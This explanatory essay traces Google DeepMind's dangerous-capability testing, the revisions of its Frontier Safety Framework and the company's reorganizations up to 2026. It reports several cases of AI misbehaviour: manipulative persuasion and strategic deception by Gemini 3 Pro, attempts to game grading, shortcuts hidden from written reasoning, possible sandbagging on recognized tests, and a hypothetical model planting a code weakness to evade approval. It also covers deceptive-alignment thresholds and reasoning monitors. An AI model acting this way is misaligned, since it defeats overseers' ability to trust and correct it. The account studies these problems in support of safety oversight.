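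According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, was the first model to reach the CBRN alert threshold. At first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL too, but further analysis persuaded the company that it had not.

| Model | Hacking | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | CCL not reached |
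| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL ruled out after further analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Neither reached, under revised rules |
| Gemini 4 Argon | CCL not ruled out | Biological CCL not ruled out |

Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions about cloning DNA, and about as well on a set about virology. Yet the last column of the table seems to show biological risk falling from Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro. Between the two models, Google had changed its rules to focus on the harm a model would add in the real world.

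In 2025, Phuong and colleagues published a second set of tests, on stealth and situational awareness. These were closer to the alignment team's original worry. The researchers argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its situation and could act against its overseers without their noticing. If tests show that a model lacks either ability, its developer has reason to think it safe for now, even without knowing its goals. The models of the time fell well short of the stealth and situational awareness that such harm would require.

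By the time Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its testing had grown to include 50 hacking challenges, built with an outside company, that each tested a single skill. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hardest, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 using a shortcut the designers had not intended, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google had also built 13 harder challenges that required the model to carry out a whole attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL.

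The persuasion tests had also changed. Google's researchers recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views and could use manipulative techniques, while the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate simulated conversations, it used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide.

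To test whether models could speed up AI development, the researchers used five tasks that take a human engineer several hours. Gemini 3 Pro did roughly twice as well as the 2.5 models on two of them and about the same on the rest. Its overall score was therefore still far below the alert threshold. It was mostly no better than its predecessors on stealth and situational awareness, and it solved one of four stealth challenges.

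Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, again reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The results changed in October 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological and cyber thresholds. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model could enable an attack. Google's policy is to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and threat models, and to add safeguards whenever the evidence doesn't rule out that a model has reached a CCL. Even so, Google can no longer defend the release by pointing to what the model can't do. Much of the report therefore concerns safeguards, including how well they resist attempts to get around them.

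Google found that AI was automating parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

The assessment also has a section on tendencies toward specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming was a main concern of DeepMind's safety researchers before they tested any language model for dangerous abilities. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

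### What a low score can miss

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't know how to get its best performance. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason step by step. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, anyone who had tested it at its release would have underestimated it. Extra training or better tools can also improve a model's performance, and an attacker with a stolen model would have time to try them.

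The number of attempts also affects the result. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how many attempts the testers allowed. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts, and needs only one to work, may get more out of the model than the testers did.

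Scores can also overstate the danger. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, but laboratory work also requires practical skill that people don't get from reading. Google DeepMind therefore looked at early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted biological laboratory tasks with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. Such a trial tests much more directly than an exam whether models help people do laboratory work. But it is slow, and by the time of the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, the trial's Gemini model was a generation old.

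A model that recognizes a test poses a different problem, because it may behave well or underperform on purpose. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognizes it every time. This is a particular problem for tests of stealth and situational awareness, since a model good enough at both could deliberately fail them. Low scores on these tests are therefore most convincing for weak models. Google checked for test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its biological tests of Gemini 4 Argon.

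One possible check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. But training can easily make this check less reliable. Dragan and Popa described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so someone reading the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

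Developers can spoil tests in a similar way by training a model on the questions, deliberately or because the questions have leaked onto the internet. Shevlane and colleagues compared the deliberate version to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They also warned that under their own proposal, developers who keep changing their training until a model passes may, over many generations, select for methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

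Even a perfect test of ability would not measure what a model is inclined to do. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts still thought severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. This argument is reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it would fail for a model with the same tendency and better skills. For such a model, Google would need either evidence about the model's goals or safeguards that work whatever those goals are.

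Outsiders also have to rely mostly on what a company chooses to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers had published by July 2025. It lists eight pages on severe risks in Google's 17-page model card, and half a page on outside testing. Anthropic had published a 29-page alignment assessment and a separate 25-page report on safeguards. Page counts are a crude measure of openness, and the Argon report is more than 90 pages long.

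### Shah's doubts about testing before release

Shah, whose own organization developed these tests, thinks testing every model before release gets too much emphasis, though many people who work on AI safety want companies to do it. He told Wiblin in the December 2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours that launch schedules matter a great deal to companies, which want to release a finished model as soon as possible. If the tests have to fit between the end of training and the launch, their designers are under pressure to make them fast. They could probably design better tests with more time.

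He also thought the benefit was small, because AI progress is fairly smooth and the previous model's results are a decent guide to the next one's. If the alert threshold is well below the point of real danger, a company can rely on a test it ran a month ago. Shah said the Frontier Safety Framework had worked this way since its first version. Google did something similar with Gemini 3 Pro. It ran the full CBRN tests and the stealth tests on an earlier version of the model, and did only limited further CBRN testing on the final one.

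Shah's last point was that a misaligned model is more dangerous inside the company, where it may have broad permissions and perhaps access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. It has much less access when a member of the public uses it through a website. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use.

Shah made an exception for a model's tendencies. Small changes in the last stages of training can make a model behave much worse than its predecessor, so a safety argument that relies on good behavior requires testing the model itself. Google already runs such tests for everyday harms, such as whether a model will help write a suicide note, and Shah said it doesn't launch a model that does too badly on them.

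The Gemini results give his argument mixed support. For hacking, the buffer worked much as he described. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, and well over a year passed before Google had a model for which it couldn't rule out the CCL. For CBRN, the first model to reach the alert threshold was also one for which Google initially couldn't rule out the CCL, so the buffer gave no advance warning. That model turned out not to have reached the CCL, but nobody knew this when it reached the alert threshold.

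One reason to test a model before release is that release exposes it to many more people, some of them hostile, who will try things the developer never did. The developer can withdraw the model afterwards, but it can't undo an attack. To address the problem of launch schedules, Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about launch dates. They also suggested that a company could plan other uses for its computers in case it had to stop a training run. Their advice doesn't contradict Shah, who was describing how companies actually behave. Deadlines also affect what the public learns. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

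Earlier testing would resolve part of the disagreement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended testing for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it. Such tests would come before much of the internal use that worries Shah and leave more time before the launch. Shevlane and colleagues likewise thought a developer might need to test a model before giving it to its own engineers as a coding assistant.

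Shah's argument is weakest if AI begins to do most AI research. He accepts that progress could then become very fast in calendar time, though he expects it to remain smooth relative to the computing power and labor that go into it. Month-old test results would be a poor guide, so a company would have to repeat its tests after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed amount of time. Shah says it would be hard to fit these tests in between training and launch.

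### What the work required

The gridworld research had needed only a few people and small simulated boards. Anyone with the code and a modest computer could repeat most of the experiments, and when an idea failed, the researchers lost little more than time.

Testing Gemini 3 Pro required access to the model before its release and people who could judge its answers about weapons and hacking. It also required 610 participants, an ethics committee and several groups of outside testers, one of which used about 75,000 prompts. The five AI research tasks took up to 240 hours to run for each model, since the researchers ran each task 24 times with a two-hour limit. Shevlane and colleagues thought frontier developers had a special responsibility to support such work because few others had the models and the expertise. They considered a developer's own testing irreplaceable, since its staff know how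 the model was built and can examine it more closely than outsiders.

Researchers could not have done this work without capable language models, because an agent trained on a gridworld can't argue for an opinion or write code. The merger was less essential, since DeepMind already had language models and outsiders could do some testing too. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. By May 2023, Phuong was already leading a project at DeepMind called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. A small team could run a game like that, but testing every major Gemini model in several areas required money and staff from the company that was about to sell those models.

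## The Frontier Safety Framework: turning tests into company rules

If a model solves more hacking challenges than its predecessor, someone has to decide whether Google may still release it and what protection it needs first. Google DeepMind's seven-page *Frontier Safety Framework* set out Google's first rules for such decisions. Google published it on May 17, 2024, two months after Phuong and colleagues published their tests of Gemini 1.0. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025.

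### How the first version worked

The framework starts from harms. Google's researchers take a field in which a model could do severe damage, work out the main ways this could happen, and ask what a model would need to be able to do at a minimum. That minimum is the critical capability level (CCL). The first version had seven CCLs in four areas:

- **Autonomy:** acquiring resources and using them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware
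- **Biosecurity:** helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or helping an expert develop a new one
- **Cybersecurity:** attacking poorly defended organizations without human help, or helping an amateur carry out a sophisticated attack
- **Machine learning research:** greatly speeding up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or automating it at a fraction of the cost of human labor

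Google then designs "early warning evaluations", which have to show that a model is approaching a CCL before it gets there. Google aimed to run them every time its models' effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model). Effective compute combines computing power, model size, amount of data and algorithmic improvements into one measure. A sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

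Suppose a model would reach a CCL at 100 units of effective compute. The tests have to trigger a warning by 100/6, or about 17 units. If a model at 16 units doesn't trigger it, the next round of tests comes at 96 units at the latest, still short of the CCL. The schedule therefore guarantees Google a warning, but Google may have little time to act on it, because in this worst case the model needs only about 4% more compute to reach the threshold.

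After an alarm, Google draws up a response plan with two kinds of protection. Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, since a thief could remove any safeguards. These mitigations ranged from ordinary corporate controls to hardware that lets almost nobody access the weights. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get the model to do. At the highest level, nobody could use the dangerous capability, but Google acknowledged that achieving this was an open research problem.

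Google wrote that if the protections weren't ready in time, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. It had not yet decided which level of protection each CCL required.

### Cyber uplift from threat model to response

"Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone who wants to do harm. In 2024, a model met Google's threshold for uplift in hacking, then called "cyber enablement", if it could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. In February 2025, Google changed the threshold to making high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than they would be with the AI tools of 2024.

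To estimate such savings, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. Its researchers divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to stealing or destroying data. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of each phase, and the researchers estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

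Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $600,000 to find and exploit a weakness. A model that did this part for free would cut the total to $400,000, making the attack 2.5 times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, the model would also have to remove three quarters of the remaining cost. A model can excel at one phase and still fall well short of the threshold, which is a good reason to test whole attacks as well as single skills.

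In September 2025, Google changed the definition again. A model would now meet it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as how much the model helps each of them. Halving the cost of an attack that thousands of criminals might attempt could do more damage than a tenfold reduction in the cost of one that only a few governments would consider. The new definition reflects harm more directly, but outsiders can no longer compare an estimated saving with a published number.

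Although Gemini 3 Pro reached only the alert threshold on the hacking challenges, Google continued to deploy safeguards as a precaution. If a model reaches the CCL, the current rules recommend a level of security for its weights and require a safety case before outside release, which is an argument, open to review, that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The reviewers may consider how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely Google plans to release the model and how often people attempt such attacks.

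They may also consider whether another company's model already offers the same capability with weaker protection, since Google's release would then add less risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

The safeguards that Google DeepMind covered for Gemini 4 Argon include monitoring after launch, enforcement against users' accounts and a trusted-access program called Fairwind.

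### Misuse first

The framework's method resembles the team's earlier work on threat models, because Google's researchers described paths to harm before choosing what to test. But the first framework was almost entirely about misuse, whereas the 2022 reviews were about misaligned AI.

The clearest example is autonomy, where Google defined the risk as people misusing a model that can acquire resources and copy itself, even though such a model could also be the escaped AI in the team's own threat model. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) stated that the main goal for autonomy, cybersecurity and biosecurity was to assess what hostile people could do with an advanced model. It listed misaligned AI only as a possible addition.

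The protections were also designed to prevent misuse. A filter that refuses dangerous requests can stop a user, but it does little against a model that works against its developers from inside the company. Securing the weights helps with both problems because it makes it harder for a thief to steal a model and for a model to copy itself to outside computers.

Google credited much of the framework's structure to "responsible capability scaling", an approach it traced to the UK government, the evaluation group METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests came from Phuong's project. The 2022 reviews therefore seem to have shaped the thinking behind the framework more than its thresholds.

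The researchers still worried about misalignment, and Dragan and colleagues described the framework as a complement to alignment research. Misuse may also have been easier to write rules for, because past attacks have known methods and costs, while nobody has records of an AI takeover. Google later had the same problem with automated AI research. Because the scenarios were abstract and had no historical data, it set those CCLs by overall judgment instead of trying to calculate the resulting harm.

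### The dispute over commitments

Critics objected as soon as the framework came out. One forum post was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Another, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed hope that DeepMind had rushed to publish something before the following week's AI summit in Seoul and would soon share stronger rules.

One complaint was that the framework contained no commitments. Google wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models on schedule. Even where it promised to put work on hold, it left itself the option of taking other steps instead, and it expected the whole document to change substantially.

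In its August 2024 summary, the team agreed that the framework included no commitments, but said that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to evolve. It said that what mattered in the end was whether the work got done, and pointed out that it had tested Gemini 1.5 and reported the results. It considered those results sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

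This is a fair reply for Gemini 1.5. A company can do good work without promising to, and it can break its promises. But a commitment matters most when it conflicts with the company's other goals, for example when a bad result would delay a launch, and the Gemini 1.5 results created no such conflict.

The reply also depends on outsiders being able to tell whether the work got done. At the Seoul summit, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. In 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published a model card, so although it may well have done the tests, nobody outside the company could check them.

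Later versions weakened the language on stopping work but tightened the rules for release. In February 2025, Google replaced "would put on hold" with a statement that a response plan "may involve" a hold. It also added that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. By September it had removed both passages. It had also introduced a rule that a model at a misuse CCL could go on general release only after a corporate body had approved the safety case. This release rule is closer to a commitment than anything in the first version, although Google still assesses its own safety case. Under the September version, Google could keep developing such a model without deployment safeguards, provided its weights were secure enough.

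### What changed in the revisions

| Version | Date | Cyber uplift threshold | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | An amateur can carry out severe attacks | Possible future addition |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | High-impact attacks become at least ten times cheaper | Exploratory section with two CCLs |
| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Two CCLs, for illustration only |
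| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Unchanged, but with stronger recommended security | One tracked level, with regular risk assessments |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) filled the main gap in the first version by recommending a security level for each misuse CCL. Using a scale from RAND, a research organization, it recommended level 2 for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

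It also added a section on deceptive alignment, by which Google meant AI systems purposefully undermining human control. A model reaches the first of two new CCLs when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second when this monitoring is no longer enough, and Google had no remedy for that yet.

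This section is much closer to the consensus threat model of 2022, in which an AI learns that it is in training and hides its aims. Shah and Farquhar wrote that Google was the first company with a misalignment section in such a framework. Google also removed autonomy as a separate area, explaining that the misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk. Google had treated autonomy as a misuse risk in 2024, but nine months later it treated autonomy mainly as a misalignment risk.

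Version 3.0, also titled *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), added harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change many people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. It seemed to weaken the section on misalignment, which Google now called "illustrative only" and which set no conditions for release. But it also required a safety case before large-scale use inside the company of any model that reached a CCL for AI research, partly because such a model might be better able to undermine human control. Concern about misalignment therefore helped shape a requirement in the AI research section before the misalignment section had any of its own.

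Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, combined the two subjects and introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs) for harm that would be significant but less than severe. The first CCL for deceptive alignment became a TCL with almost the same wording. When a model reaches this level, Google must regularly assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards.

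This gave the misalignment threshold real consequences for the first time, but placed it in the less severe category. Google appears to think that misalignment becomes a severe risk once models do much of the work of AI research. Google may also accept the risk at this level if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This exception is less cautious than Shevlane and colleagues' rule of assuming misalignment, and it depends on how good Google's tests of tendencies have become.

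Version 3.1 is the newest version of the framework listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against CCLs and TCLs, and devotes about 30 pages to loss of control.

### Who wrote the rules, and what they reveal about motives

In August 2024, the team said it was pleased that such a "small team" had led Google's strategy in this area, and that it had shown the approach could work at a large technology company as well as at small startups. Google's framework had to cover many products across the company, more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's did. According to Dragan and colleagues, the Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work across the company. Even if a small team led the work, it could not have set the rules alone. Eight people, including Shah, developed the first version under seven leaders, and Google DeepMind thanked another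 26 contributors by name, including Phuong and the senior Google executives James Manyika and Kent Walker.

By July 2026, the work was no longer mainly the team's own; Shah and Farquhar wrote that it had spread across "a huge number of teams" at Google. They thought the framework had helped the company start developing safeguards well before it needed them. They gave the example of probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to Google's products was complicated because it affected many parts of the software that runs the models.

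Because so many people worked on the framework, it doesn't reliably show what any one of them believed. Shah worked on both the 2022 reviews and the first framework, but its emphasis on misuse could have come from him, from an executive or from a compromise. Some passages clearly reflect the company's interests. In version 2.0, Google argued against stronger security for hacking capabilities partly on the grounds that it would hinder innovation. Regulation may also have influenced the framework, since version 3.0 uses the terms "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities", which also appear in the European Union's AI Act.

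The misalignment section is better evidence of what motivated the researchers. Google's products had no obvious need for rules on deceptive alignment in February 2025. Krakovna and Lindner were among the contributors to the second version, though Google had not listed them as contributors to the first. The researchers probably brought an existing concern into a company document, which is hard to explain if product demands alone had set their agenda. But the section required little of Google at first. The company expressed no opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was, and within eight months it had called the thresholds illustrative. Google has not published drafts or meeting notes, which could show who argued for these changes.

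## The organizational record: the Google Brain merger and the demands of Gemini

Google's announcements about who reports to whom, along with press interviews with people inside the company, are strong evidence that commercial pressure changed DeepMind after late 2022. The evidence that this pressure changed what the safety researchers studied is weaker. If Google's managers ever told the safety teams what to study, they did not do so publicly.

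### From ChatGPT to Gemini

Nolan (2026) wrote in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared ChatGPT would hurt its core search business. Cofounder Sergey Brin came out of retirement to help with AI and worked to motivate the staff, as he did again in 2026, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

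Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of a philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, reports that Hassabis compared the arrival of OpenAI and Microsoft to tanks on the lawn and called the situation wartime. According to the profile, DeepMind's researchers had much less freedom to do pure research after the merger. But Gabriel's team had been warning about bias, false information and misplaced trust in language models since 2021, before the situation Hassabis described.

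Alphabet changed how it accounted for DeepMind before it reorganized. It had counted DeepMind among its "Other Bets", investments with less immediate impact. In February 2023, Alba and Love reported, Alphabet said it would count DeepMind as a corporate cost from that year on because its other businesses were using DeepMind's technology.

The merger followed in April. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis announced it in *Google DeepMind*. Pichai said its purpose was to build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly". Hassabis would lead the work on general AI, which would help power Google's next products. Jeff Dean, who became chief scientist, would head the most important technical projects. The first of these projects was a series of models able to handle more than text, which became Gemini.

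Hassabis's note, published by Google DeepMind, announced that Eli Collins, a vice president of product, would join his leadership team and that a new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee the direction of research. If the company did redirect its safety researchers, this board is an obvious place to look for the decision. But neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the AGI safety teams, and Shane Legg, who later became the safety team's executive sponsor, helped choose the board's members.

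Google kept moving groups in and out of the laboratory over the next three years.

| Date | Change | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | DeepMind and Google Brain merge | Faster progress, with combined talent and computing power |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams move from Google Research to Google DeepMind | To be closer to where people build the models |
| October 2024 | The team behind the Gemini app joins Google DeepMind | Better feedback and faster deployment |
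| August 2026 | Hassabis hands daily operations to Kavukcuoglu | Time for science and long-term strategy |
| September 2026 | About 90 risk staff move to Google's global affairs division | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

After the two moves of 2024, the safety researchers belonged to the same unit as the people who trained Gemini and the people who turned it into a consumer product. Google's *Building for our AI future* announced the first move. At the same time, the company gathered its model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. When the app team followed, Mobile World Live quoted Pichai as wanting to "keep increasing the pace of progress". The researchers could probably tell what the company wanted without an order from a manager.

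### The safety organization under Dragan

Anca Dragan arrived from the University of California, Berkeley, in late 2023, about half a year after the merger. By August 2024 her organization had three parts. Gemini Safety trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for people with differing values and viewpoints. Dragan led the third part, AGI Safety and Alignment, with Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr.

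Geoffrey Irving, who led one of the two technical teams in 2022, was not among those leaders and has since left the company. His team mainly studied how to help people supervise AI that may know more than they do. That research continued as part of AGI Safety and Alignment, so his departure is poor evidence that Google was closing it down.

The separate Gemini Safety group gave the other researchers some protection from product work. In August 2024, a member of the AGI team replied to an outsider who thought practical safety work should be the team's "bread and butter". The team member guessed that doing only that work would slow the team's research roughly tenfold, because most of the work of making current products safe has little to do with misalignment. The team member thought some practical work was still worth doing because it revealed problems nobody would otherwise think of, but said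 it should not be the main activity while models were "still not that capable". Models had become much more capable by July 2026, when the team explained why it had taken up Gemini's priorities.

The AGI team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% by August 2024. Together these come to

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

so the team had nearly doubled in 20 months. It then had 30 to 50 people, which suggests that it had between about 16 and 26 at the end of 2022. The figures leave out the people working on the safety of current products, so this growth did not come from simply counting Gemini's safety staff.

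All three explanations predict growth like this. A company about to sell a powerful model needs people to test it. Researchers who found GPT-4 alarming would have wanted to join a safety team, and executives who found it alarming would have wanted to pay for one. Shah had also been pressing DeepMind to make alignment a core priority, and success would have led to growth like this. To tell the three explanations apart, one would need to know who asked for the new positions and what the new people worked on. The growth does count against one version of the corporate explanation, in which Google underfunded long-term safety research to pay for products.

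Dragan also brought her own reasons for worrying less about side effects. In her October 2024 talk, she recalled a problem that had occupied her nine or ten years earlier, which was how a robot told to clean a room would know to leave a beautiful house of cards standing. Shah, then a student in her Berkeley laboratory, worked on one answer, in which the robot infers that somebody cares about the cards because they are still standing.

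By 2024 she could ask Gemini the question, and it would answer that the person probably wanted to keep the house of cards. She now worried that a model may correctly predict what people would object to and still pursue something else, because developers have no reliable way to turn that knowledge into the model's goal. She gave the example of a model that developers reward whenever Google puts its code into use. If they later let it work unsupervised, it might plant a weakness that allows it to keep adding code without approval.

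This is the most direct statement by a leader of DeepMind's safety work that language models changed her thinking about side effects. It doesn't explain why Krakovna stopped, because Dragan was still at Berkeley then. Language models also removed only part of the old problem, since a system can know that people value a house of cards and still not protect it. But given Dragan's account, she probably didn't need any pressure from Google to leave impact penalties out of her plans.

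### A hundred requirements and no veto

Gemini could influence safety research even if nobody gave an order. In his December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah described it as one set of weights, running on one software system, that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, including following instructions, answering quickly, handling many languages and being safe. When developers change the training to improve one of these, they often make others worse in ways they didn't anticipate.

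Suppose a change has only a 2% chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it damages none of them is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so about seven times in eight the developers would have something to repair. The numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible safety improvement can wait a long time for its turn. Filters that sit outside the model are much easier to change, because developers can aim them at particular prompts without retraining anything.

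Shah therefore advised people who worry about AI to think of the companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He did not mean this literally, since DeepMind had paid for an AGI safety team for years when nobody required it to. But a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, and everyone in it is busy. Outsiders who want a change should specify it exactly and show that it won't compromise the company's other requirements.

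If Shah is right, some kinds of safety research are much easier to add to Gemini than others. A test for hacking skills leaves the model unchanged, and a monitor or filter works alongside it. An impact penalty would change the reward during training and therefore the weights, which are the hardest thing to change. This is perhaps the best argument that product demands favored the newer work, and it fits the team's later need for engineers who could put safeguards into production. But it cannot explain why the side-effects papers stopped in 2020, before Gemini existed.

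Wiblin told Shah that his listeners' most common question was whether the safety team could veto the training or release of a dangerous model. Shah said that it couldn't, that its role was advisory, and that Pichai's decision would stand if he disagreed with a recommendation. Shah would take a concern to Dragan, who by then also co-led Gemini's post-training, when developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of data. If she agreed, she would recommend to those above her that Google not launch the model.

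He also disliked the question, because asking for a veto assumes that the safety team and the rest of the company are opponents, and he thought that was an unhealthy way to run a company. He saw his job as giving decision makers the right information.

Warning executives works if they make bad decisions mainly because they lack information. A veto matters when they understand the warning and still want to launch. Dragan's two jobs make the problem worse in one respect, because her place in Gemini's leadership gives her more influence to argue for safety but also makes her partly responsible for getting the model finished.

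Shah looked outside the company for protection against bad decisions. He agreed almost entirely with Wiblin's suggestion that governments supervise AI companies as central banks supervise commercial banks, with experts who know the details and are in constant contact with the companies. He also praised AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of companies' safety practices, and said working on something like it would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers.

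Alex Turner's experience shows how far internal persuasion can fail. After developing attainable utility preservation, Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. In 2026 he campaigned inside Google against a contract that would let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. He tried to win over Jeff Dean, but Google signed the contract in April. More than 580 employees later signed a letter of protest, and Turner resigned in June. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he wrote that powerful people and institutions had failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure. A safety warning about a model might get a better hearing than an objection to a military contract, but executives in this case had plenty of information and went ahead.

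### Safety reports on a launch schedule

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of Google launching a model before publishing its safety report, which the company said was on its way. When Gemini 3 Pro launched that November, its frontier safety report came out at about the same time, and the complaints were about the report's contents.

Wiblin asked Shah about several of these complaints, which came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety. Mowshowitz objected that Google had reported the persuasion results only as odds ratios, which compare one model with another but don't show how persuasive either is. Shah said another team had run that study and had probably just chosen the graph it considered most important. He expected a fuller paper later.

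Mowshowitz also objected that Google gave too little detail about a second set of hacking tests, though they had been important in deciding that the model was below the danger threshold. Shah replied that the tests were still partly under construction. He was confident they were good enough for the decision, but said that if Google had published the details, its next report would have needed a whole section to explain why the old results were no longer comparable. Wiblin pointed out that a cynic would find this reason convenient.

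Shah said more broadly that a frontier safety report mainly records that Google has formally judged a model safe to release. He said outsiders who want to check the reasoning need something at least as thorough as an academic paper. When Wiblin asked whether writing one in time for a launch was impractical, Shah said it was. Shah defends the reports, but his account implies that the release schedule limits what the public can check.

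Staff cannot always fill in what the reports omit. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes researchers restricted by nondisclosure agreements. If managers had pushed safety researchers off a subject, those researchers might not be free to say so. Anonymous interviews are more useful here. DeepMind employees complained to Nolan about problems including 60-hour weeks, missed deadlines and an absent chief executive. None of those she quoted mentioned interference with safety research, although the current employees were engineers and may not have known of any.

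### The transfer of 2026

In August 2026, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was about to move a team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind. Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*, attributed the report to an internal email that the newspaper had seen. The AI responsibility team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. It was to join global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

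Some staff feared for their independence. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and managers refused their requests.

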